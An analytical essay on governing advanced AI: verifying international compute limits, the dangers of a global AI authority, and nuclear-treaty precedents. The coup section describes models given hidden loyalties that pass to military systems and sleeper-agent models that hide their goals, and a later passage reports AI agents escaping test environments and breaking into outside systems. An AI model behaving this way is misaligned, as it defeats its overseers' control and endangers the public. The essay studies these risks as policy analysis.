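A good safety rule can also hurt a company's competitors, so the most useful evidence of the company's motives comes from proposals that would improve safety without putting competitors at a disadvantage. One such proposal is to offer public money for the audits of any developer that can't easily afford them. A company would lose nothing by agreeing if it wanted everyone to be safe, but would have a reason to object if it wanted to burden its rivals. Another test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than anyone else. Anthropic had the strongest public model in November 2026, so a mandatory wait before new models help to build their successors would probably hurt it most if the wait applied only to the leaders. Its support for such a rule is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its support for audits.

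In a confidential draft, Anthropic asked Congress for a weaker blocking power than Amodei had described in public. The change had no obvious rival to harm, so it looks less like an attempt to burden competitors than an attempt to limit what the government could do to Anthropic. Lawmakers can address the first motive by exempting small companies, and the second by giving developers a quick appeal after a model is blocked.

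Judging by their records so far, Anthropic would probably accept mandatory audits and incident reports, and OpenAI would if they were federal requirements. Meta has been more reluctant, at least in Europe. No frontier developer has yet backed a specific bill that would let a regulator stop its next model without proof of imminent danger. Amodei says he will spend the coming months campaigning for state and federal laws that include a power to delay risky releases. Legislators can test how far he and his competitors would support that power by putting it in a bill and publicly asking each company what wording it would change.

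## Whether compliance could be verified

Many of the companies and governments in this dispute say they would accept limits if their rivals kept them too. They therefore need *verification*, a way to check whether the others are complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that without it, countries might refuse to restrict their own companies, even if they would prefer that everyone held back.

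How good the checks must be depends on what a cheat hopes to gain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how to find secret AI facilities, uses a standard condition from game theory. A rational government cheats only if

p × penalty < (1 − p) × gain,

where p is the chance that someone catches it. Cheating stops paying once p rises above gain / (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance has to be 90%. A government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant sees an enormous gain, so only very good checks would deter it. A government that expects to lose control of the system sees little to gain, and fairly weak checks might do.

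*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that already exist, and making sure that monitored chips do only what the agreement allows. It reviews eight proposals and finds that most of the effort has gone into monitored chips, although hidden chips are the most likely to defeat an agreement.

The table shows how soon each method could be ready and what it would expose. The estimates come mainly from MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the Oxford initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) by Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester.

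| Method | Time to get ready | What the inspected country reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Under a year | Who has how many chips, and where |
| Counting chips in declared data centers | Under a year | Layout and capacity of each site |
| Satellite images | In use now | Little that isn't already visible |
| Power records | Usable now for large sites | Electricity use, including that of unrelated businesses |
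| Chips that report their location | 2 to 4 years | Approximate location |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Several months at best; more likely 2 to 3 years | Data passing between chips, unless the device keeps it sealed |
| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Details of chip design |
| Re-running declared training | Years; small pilots now | Code, data and model weights, unless both sides trust the computer that re-runs it |
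| Interviews and whistleblowers | Little preparation | Whatever the staff know |

### Chip production and sales

New chips should be fairly easy to count because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. An inspectorate could register each chip at the factory, then match it to a sale and a data center. The records would reveal who the customers are and how much they order. Companies prefer to keep this information private, but it would not help a rival build a better model.

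Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to an owner, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips could remain unaccounted for.

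A project with a million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could complete 10^27 FLOP in under 12 days. Nobody suggests that a single owner has all the missing chips, but inspectors would have to account for many more of them before a government could rely on sales records alone.

New chips could help by reporting roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect their keys well enough against a powerful state.

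### Finding the data centers

An agreement would normally start with each country declaring its AI data centers and the chips in them. These declarations would not prove compliance, but inspectors could check them. They would also make inspectors' work simpler, because an undeclared site would be a violation whatever its chips were doing.

Satellites can already find the largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an open database updated on November 23, 2026, uses satellite images and building permits to estimate each site's computing capacity and power demand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment is the main clue, because billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without massive chillers.

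Data centers are harder to identify in satellite images when they are smaller. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image-classification program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at full speed, these chips would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP but just over a day to reach 10^24, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Satellites could therefore be much more useful for verifying a high limit than a low one.

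Electricity records are a second clue because AI data centers tend to draw a lot of power day and night, but so do cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable way to choose sites to visit but a poor basis for an accusation.

Random visits could cover some of what these methods miss. If a fraction f of the candidate buildings belongs to a secret project, n random inspections find at least one of them with probability

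1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the fraction is 1%, inspectors need about 300 visits for a 95% chance of success. If it is 0.1%, they need about 3,000. A large country could manage either number, but most of the owners would be innocent businesses with their own reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

### Inspectors on site

Inspecting a declared data center takes no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This would establish where the chips are, but not what they are used for.

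AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors could check compliance with rules that counting chips cannot verify, such as a ban on letting AI run its own research. Under its proposal, *whole-lab inspection*, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, most of which the companies already keep. They would have much the same access as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, but would work for a rival government.

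Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about the present, judging in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The two assessments differ mainly over secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that governments will insist on protecting sensitive models and data even from inspectors, whereas AI Frontiers would let inspectors see almost everything, arguing that this would do little harm because spies and hackers can steal the same information anyway.

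That argument is least convincing for the country in the lead. The United States would show China its best methods and see less advanced ones in return, and it could not take the knowledge back if the agreement collapsed. A leading country might still accept that loss if it feared superintelligence enough. Whole-lab inspection is therefore technically possible today but politically very difficult.

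### Devices that report what chips are doing

Engineers hope to build devices that can prove a rule is being followed without showing inspectors the underlying work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for one, a gateway that records the data entering and leaving a cluster of chips so that both sides can check it later.

Such a system can rely on a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters calculated from a much larger file. Any change to the file would produce a different string. A country can hand over the string today, keep the file secret, and prove a year later that it has not altered it. The gateway would supply evidence of what declared chips did, but it would not detect undeclared chips or show whether the work was allowed.

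Chips could also monitor themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari points out that Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering. RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a serious flaw in a chip's hardware may be impossible to repair after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

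Separate monitoring devices avoid that cost because technicians can attach them to chips already in use. Precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but would leave more of the chips' activity unexplained.

Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler option that requires no access to code. Technicians would divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. The restriction might also hinder permitted work with images and video. Still, it reveals almost nothing about a company's methods, which makes it one of the more promising ways to soon enforce a limit on training.

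### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves its code, its data and copies of the model at various stages. Inspectors pick segments at random, rerun them and see whether the results match. They then add up the computing time the confirmed work accounts for.

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which makes 24 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 23 million of them (96%), 1 million remain. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is enough for 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors could rule out a secret training run of 10^27 FLOP at that site, but not a smaller one that still exceeded MIRI's limit.

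Repeating the work exposes a company's most valuable secrets, including its model weights. Harack and colleagues would therefore do it in a neutral data center that both countries help to build and guard. The inspecting side would make sure the computers' results were genuine, while the inspected side would control what information left the building. Nobody has built such a data center for this purpose. The nearest precedent that Baker and colleagues mention is a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined ran confidential safety tests.

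Inspectors need more access to verify rules about what a model can do than rules about its size. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarizes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which wants verification to cover a model's capabilities and safety tests as well as its training. Inspectors would have to run the model to check its capabilities and safety tests, as they would to check a limit on perplexity. A cap on compute is a less accurate measure of danger, but it lets countries keep more information secret.

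### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%.

Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymity, and financial rewards. Inspectors would ask only a short list of agreed questions, to keep conversations about secret training runs from straying into trade secrets.

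The 94% is probably too high, because colleagues' decisions are not independent. They may all be loyal to the same cause or afraid of the same police. Automation is also a growing problem. If AI agents did enough of the research that a project needed 30 people instead of 287, the chance would fall to 26%. People would still have to build and maintain the data centers, but they might not know what the chips were being used to train.

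### What several layers add up to

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Suppose each has a 30% chance of catching a particular violation. If they really are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

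1 − 0.7^6 = 0.88.

Suppose instead that all six layers depend on something that might fail, such as a single organization that handles their findings. There is a 50% chance that it fails, in which case every layer misses the violation. Otherwise, each layer has a 60% chance of catching it. Each layer still succeeds 30% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one catches the violation drops to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^6), or about 50%. Adding a hundred more layers with the same weakness could not raise that chance above 50%.

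| Arrangement | Chance of catching the violation |
|---|---|
| One layer | 30% |
| Six independent layers | 88% |
| Six layers that share a weakness | 50% |
| Three technical layers that share a weakness, three independent human ones | 82% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why combining devices with interviews would be worthwhile even if the devices were excellent. Under the condition for deterrence, an 82% chance of detection is enough unless the gain from cheating exceeds about 4.5 times the penalty, whereas a 50% chance fails as soon as the gain exceeds the penalty.

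Layers add up in this way only if they guard against the same violation. A government that wants to cheat can choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 95% of illegal training in declared data centers but find only 20% of secret data centers, the agreement's real detection rate is close to 20%. Better monitoring of declared chips would then achieve very little, which is a good reason to worry about the imbalance that Koopmanschap and Barten found in existing proposals.

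### Better algorithms and invisible research

Any limit on compute becomes harder to verify as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the compute required falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's researchers cite. After a little over two years, it would take 10,000 chips, and satellites start to become unreliable at detecting sites of about that size. After a little over four years, it would take 1,000. Faster chips would shorten both periods.

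Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then have many more buildings to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most did not house AI chips, but inspectors would first have to determine which ones did.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep AI below a given level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while societies prepare defenses against them. Verification of this kind suits a slowdown better than a ban lasting decades, unless the ban also covers research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

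But research leaves far fewer traces than a data center does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, from detecting secret projects to monitoring high-risk organizations more closely. It ranks them by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is more a research agenda than a tested system. Inspectors inside a known company could probably spot a banned series of experiments. Elsewhere, they would depend largely on people willing to give them information. This is a serious weakness in MIRI's plan, which relies on both limits.

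Delay brings another difficulty. Ansari warns that chipmaking may stay this concentrated only about as long as engineers need to develop the better devices.

### Tests that would settle the question

Small trials have started. The engineering company Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system to re-run work from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing methods on H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded *red team*, a group of experts who try to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

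Funding for devices that could verify compliance has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of these devices in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a broader group in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI, so the devices' immaturity is not yet proof that they cannot work.

Four further tests would be especially useful. In the first, the United States and China would each choose a region, compare chip makers' sales records with what inspectors find there, and publish the share of chips still missing. If that share were close to zero, a limit on training would look much more practical. If a fifth of the chips were missing, negotiators would know they needed a higher limit or a better search.

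A blind search would show how well satellites and power records together can detect data centers. Organizers would pick an area where they already knew every data center, then ask a separate team to find them. The results would give a detection rate for each size of site and a false-alarm rate, which Ansari could not find in any published study.

The two governments could also exchange inspectors at one data center each, starting with sites that run older models. After three months, each team would report what it had been able to verify, and each host would report which secrets it believed it had lost. AI Frontiers expects that loss to be tolerable and many companies fear it would not be, but neither has direct evidence.

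Finally, a single red team should test several layers together, since separate tests could easily miss a weakness that the layers share. Baker and colleagues would run pilots first, then bring in the world's best red teams, and only then mass-produce devices. That order is the cheapest, but it would take years. Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would have to begin with inspectors, cameras and whistleblowers, and add each device once it had passed its tests.

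## Whether a global authority would be too dangerous

To get better at finding secret AI projects, inspectors have to know more about everybody else. A body able to stop unauthorized AI anywhere in the world could turn the same powers on critics, rival governments or ordinary businesses. Some people therefore fear the authority more than the technology, especially if the authority would also build the only superintelligence.

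### The argument in steps

The standard term for the feared outcome is *singleton*, from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). It means a world order with one decision-maker at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control such matters as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone.

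The objection to a global AI authority runs roughly as follows:

1. A single secret project could defeat a ban on superintelligence, so the enforcer must be able to search anywhere and overpower anyone, including governments.
2. As training methods improve, the authority has to watch more buildings and more people each year to enforce the same rule.
3. A body that can overpower governments on one subject can threaten them on others, which brings it close to being a singleton.
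4. If it became corrupt, no outside power could correct it.
5. If it also had the only superintelligence, it would no longer need soldiers, officials or taxpayers, so nobody inside could correct it either.

Bostrom's essay mainly supports the fourth step. Today a badly governed state may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, and its neighbors may invade it or inspire reform. Suppose each of ten countries has an independent 10% chance of becoming a tyranny this century. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. A single world state with the same risk would have a 10% chance of putting everyone under tyranny. The expected share of people living under tyranny is 10% in both cases, but with ten countries they would almost certainly have somewhere to flee. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technology could make a singleton permanent.

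He doesn't conclude that people should prevent a singleton. A good one could end arms races, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

The third step is the weakest. An authority that deals only with AI is not a singleton as long as its members keep their armies and can dissolve it. The vetoes that MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China are a further check, but they should reassure those two countries more than Brazil, which would face two great powers that would both be allowed to attack data centers.

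### How a sole builder could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters. Even dictators depend on soldiers who follow orders and civil servants who carry them out. Forethought describes three ways in which AI could change that:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey the president, perhaps during a crisis in which nobody wanted to delay deployment.
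- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project could tell its AI engineers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. That generation could pass the allegiance on until it reached military systems. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover.

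Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if AI had become as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate is speculative, but a coup would need far fewer workers. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

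Competition makes all three routes harder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose a hidden loyalty. They also have to sell good models to the public, which spreads power more widely. A sole project could imitate some of this by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But a government could reverse that policy, while a company with competitors would lose customers if it stopped serving them.

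Forethought tentatively judged that merging the Western AI projects would be "probably net bad", mainly because it found no plan that would stop a powerful project from ignoring its own checks. It later supported an international project, which only partly reverses that view because several governments would share control. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, admits that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

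### Resilience instead of control

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the kind of control that a global authority would exercise. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals would use AI to find security flaws in their own computer systems.

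One argument against nonproliferation is that it creates a single point of failure. If safety depends on a few licensed companies, one theft of model weights can defeat it. If everyone relies on the same model, a flaw in it affects everyone, much as computer worms once spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

The other argument is that AI controls would threaten freedom. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI controls would keep expanding, from chips to published models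 to the movement of researchers, and they ask supporters to specify where the controls would stop. MIRI's draft specifies those limits, but its restrictions on research confirm part of their fear.

They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They understate how few companies can make advanced chips, though this bottleneck weakens as training gets cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires a competent government, able to fund defenses and coordinate many agencies, and that the US government has done little so far. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires their work but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stronger government powers.

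Wide access also helps attackers. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* argues that as the hacking ability of models like Claude Mythos spreads, a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. Forethought proposes sharing the best systems with several independent institutions. A legislature could have the same model as the president, for example, without anybody publishing the weights. This seems better than either extreme because it would prevent exclusive access without arming every small group.

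### Testing the "normal technology" view against 2026

The case for resilience depends partly on forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because people must turn new methods into products and then reorganize their work around them. Factories took almost 40 years to get much benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI, and predict that it will not meaningfully beat trained teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, people can keep control with audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, and a global authority would be a serious mistake.

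*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement published in Asterisk by researchers who expect rapid change from AI and others who expect much slower change, makes some testable forecasts. Both groups thought that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Within a year of the statement, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) describes how a mathematician working with Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The shared forecast was therefore too cautious, at least for mathematics. But a mathematical proof requires no clinical trials or factories, so these results are weaker evidence about how quickly AI will change medicine or manufacturing.

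The evidence on autonomy also suggests that AI's abilities are improving quickly. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

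Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to increase gradually, but in the joint statement they acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly twice the fastest pace of progress it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The main evidence against such acceleration is Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up.

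Economic data fit the normal view much better. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account of Thompson's essay, growth remained average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

The forecasts about society have held up better than those about AI's abilities, but abilities matter more to the question of a global authority. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the risk comes from using AI rather than developing it, but in 2026 agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against a system that escapes before anyone adopts it.

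Williams, who is sympathetic to the skeptics, concludes that their best arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than their opponents expect. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to that possibility. They recommend cautiously pursuing the riskiest parts of their program, such as open model releases, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### What different authorities would need

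Defenders of an agreement reply that a body that only forbids AI needs less power than one that builds it. Under a ban, nobody has a superintelligence, so the governments that restrain each other still need their soldiers and taxpayers. This removes the fifth step of the objection and much of the fourth. The table compares MIRI's prohibition body, Forethought's joint project, and an inspectorate with no power to punish.

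| | Prohibition body | Inspectorate | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must find | Every sizable cluster of AI chips, declared or hidden | Dangerous models and practices at known developers | Every cluster that could train a rival system |
| Power over research | Can ban some topics worldwide | None | Directs its own research and must approve large training runs elsewhere |
| Means of enforcement | Sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks by members | Reports to governments | Exclusion from trade in AI |
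| AI under its control | No frontier model of its own | Temporary access for testing | The most capable in the world |
| Worst likely abuse | Attacking a country on a pretext | Leaking secrets or approving a friend's dangerous model | Ruling everyone else |

An inspectorate is the least dangerous of these. It is also the easiest to agree on, since both sides of the joint statement support independent audits and want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. But it is safe mostly because it can't stop anything by itself, and others would have to act on its findings.

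A body that enforces a ban falls in between. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule. The sole-builder problem could also return when the ban ends, because they would then want a globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

### What happens without an authority

An unrestrained race could also end with one ruler. Bostrom notes that whoever gained a decisive lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up, and that a singleton created earlier by agreement might distribute the benefits more fairly. Having several competing companies would not remove the danger, because an executive or a head of state could still misuse one of them. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely developer to end up governing the world, since its own government could seize it first. But a seizure would create a hasty government project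 with no other country involved.

This reply depends on the assumption that one developer could get far ahead. If rivals always caught up within months, a race might leave many centers of power, though it could still be unsafe.

Suppose a race has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of producing a permanent dictator. Suppose also that a global authority would cut these risks to 2% and 1%, but might itself become a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thought all these outcomes equally bad should accept the authority if its chance of becoming a dictatorship was below 12%. If the race's dangers were a tenth as large and the authority cut them by the same proportion, the limit would be 1.2%.

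Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probabilities. They would choose policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and would avoid restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a good reason to start with inspections. It is less decisive about a ban, because a race would also impose risks on people who did not consent to it.

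### Limiting an authority

Voting rules can make the most dangerous decisions the hardest to take. In a joint project, continuing to train a more powerful model should require broad agreement, and a few members should be able to stop the training. A prohibition body should require broad agreement to use force. MIRI's draft would instead let any member attack a suspected violator without prior approval, which makes the threat of force more credible but the body more dangerous.

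Forethought would limit control of a joint project to democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought would also fix each country's voting weight, so that no government could gain votes by creating digital citizens.

Members can also divide control of the hardware. If each of the joint project's nine founders could shut it down, a would-be dictator would have to disable nine switches. But if each government had a 2% chance per year of using its switch by mistake or out of spite, at least one would do so in about 17% of years (1 − 0.98^9). Needless shutdowns would be expensive but much easier to recover from than a coup. Forethought similarly wants militaries to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one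 system would not affect all their AI.

Expiry dates conflict with the need for a long slowdown. If members had to renew an authority every five years and each vote had a 90% chance of passing, the authority would have about a 53% chance of lasting 30 years (0.9^6). Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A sensible compromise would let emergency powers lapse quickly but keep the basic limits on training in force until members voted to change them. An expiry date is least reliable for a joint project, which might be strong enough to ignore it.

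People outside government should also be able to review the authority. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could represent people in countries with no frontier developer. The assembly couldn't enforce its decisions, so the treaty's members would have to agree in the treaty to follow them, or at least to respond publicly.

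### Evidence that should change minds

Opponents of a global authority should become more willing to accept one if AI's acceleration spread beyond Anthropic and the leader began to pull away from its rivals, because a race would then be more likely to produce a singleton anyway. Supporters should become more willing to rely on inspections and resilience if leads stayed short and the acceleration leveled off.

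A ban would need much less surveillance if inspectors could confirm what chips were doing without reading anyone's code or messages. But if training became so cheap that inspectors had to monitor ordinary offices, the case against a ban would be much stronger.

Researchers could test how dangerous a joint project would be by checking whether auditors can detect secret loyalties in AI models. One team would plant secret loyalties in some models but not others, and independent auditors would try to tell them apart. If the auditors reliably succeeded, even when those models were more capable than the AI the auditors used, a sole builder would be easier to trust. If they often failed, no government should give that project's AI control of its army, however carefully the members had divided voting power.

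Resilience needs a similar test. Kapoor and Narayanan say open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments could measure how many hospitals, power companies and schools repair newly discovered flaws before anyone can use an open model to exploit them. If most did, restricting access would achieve little, but otherwise even a delay of a few months could prevent serious harm.

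## What earlier technology agreements show

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, and people on every side of the debate about superintelligence cite the results. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in their September article for TIME, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world must now govern AI too, as it has governed other global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organization that inspects chemical plants for banned weapons. Critics reply that private companies build AI and expect to earn far more from it than anyone ever earned from a weapon. The precedents had very different results, so it matters which of them an AI treaty would resemble.

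### An offer the Soviet Union refused

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government seriously considered giving them up. A State Department committee, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop other countries from building bombs. It proposed a UN authority that would own the world's raw materials for bombs, run every dangerous plant, and let countries keep their own power stations. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that no country would have them all if the plan collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find every sign that the committee believed the plan could work.

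Bernard Baruch, the financier President Harry Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, made it much tougher on the Soviet Union. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block that punishment. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its resources before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and their scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

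Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and would punish violators under its own laws. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The plan would probably have failed even if it had been better drafted. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined", because several obstacles could each have been enough to cause it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet military secrets. And most American officials were not very worried about an arms race, because they expected to stay ahead for years. A US intelligence report in 1949 put the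 most likely date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

Two of these obstacles have close counterparts today. A treaty that made China declare all its chips before the United States slowed its AI development would repeat Baruch's mistake of asking the rival to make concessions first. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The present hope of negotiating with China from far ahead also resembles American confidence in 1946. Officials then saw little reason to trade away the American nuclear lead while it seemed safe, and they had much less to offer once it was gone.

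*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer had wanted, but governments did found it, in 1957.

### An unequal bargain that mostly held

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 set very different obligations for countries with and without nuclear weapons. Those that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised not to share them and to negotiate "in good faith" toward disarmament, with no deadline. The others promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers gave up very little, and at the end of the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 weapons,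 according to *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk essay by Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security.

The treaty did much better at limiting the number of countries with bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, but only nine have nuclear weapons today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, and Robichaud compares its early form to a white picket fence. After India's test in 1974, exporters tightened their controls on nuclear equipment. Most governments decided that a bomb was not worth the trouble. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without one, and countries that sought one risked sanctions or air strikes.

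Some tried anyway:

- **Iraq** had a secret weapons program while it was a member of the treaty. Under the basic agreement, inspectors visited only what a country declared, so they missed it. The program came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and special UN teams destroyed it.
- **North Korea** secretly extracted plutonium. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that its declaration was false. Years of negotiations and sanctions followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
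- **Iran** hid nuclear facilities until an exiled opposition group exposed them in 2002. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe the UN sanctions that followed and the 2015 deal that limited Iran's program. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

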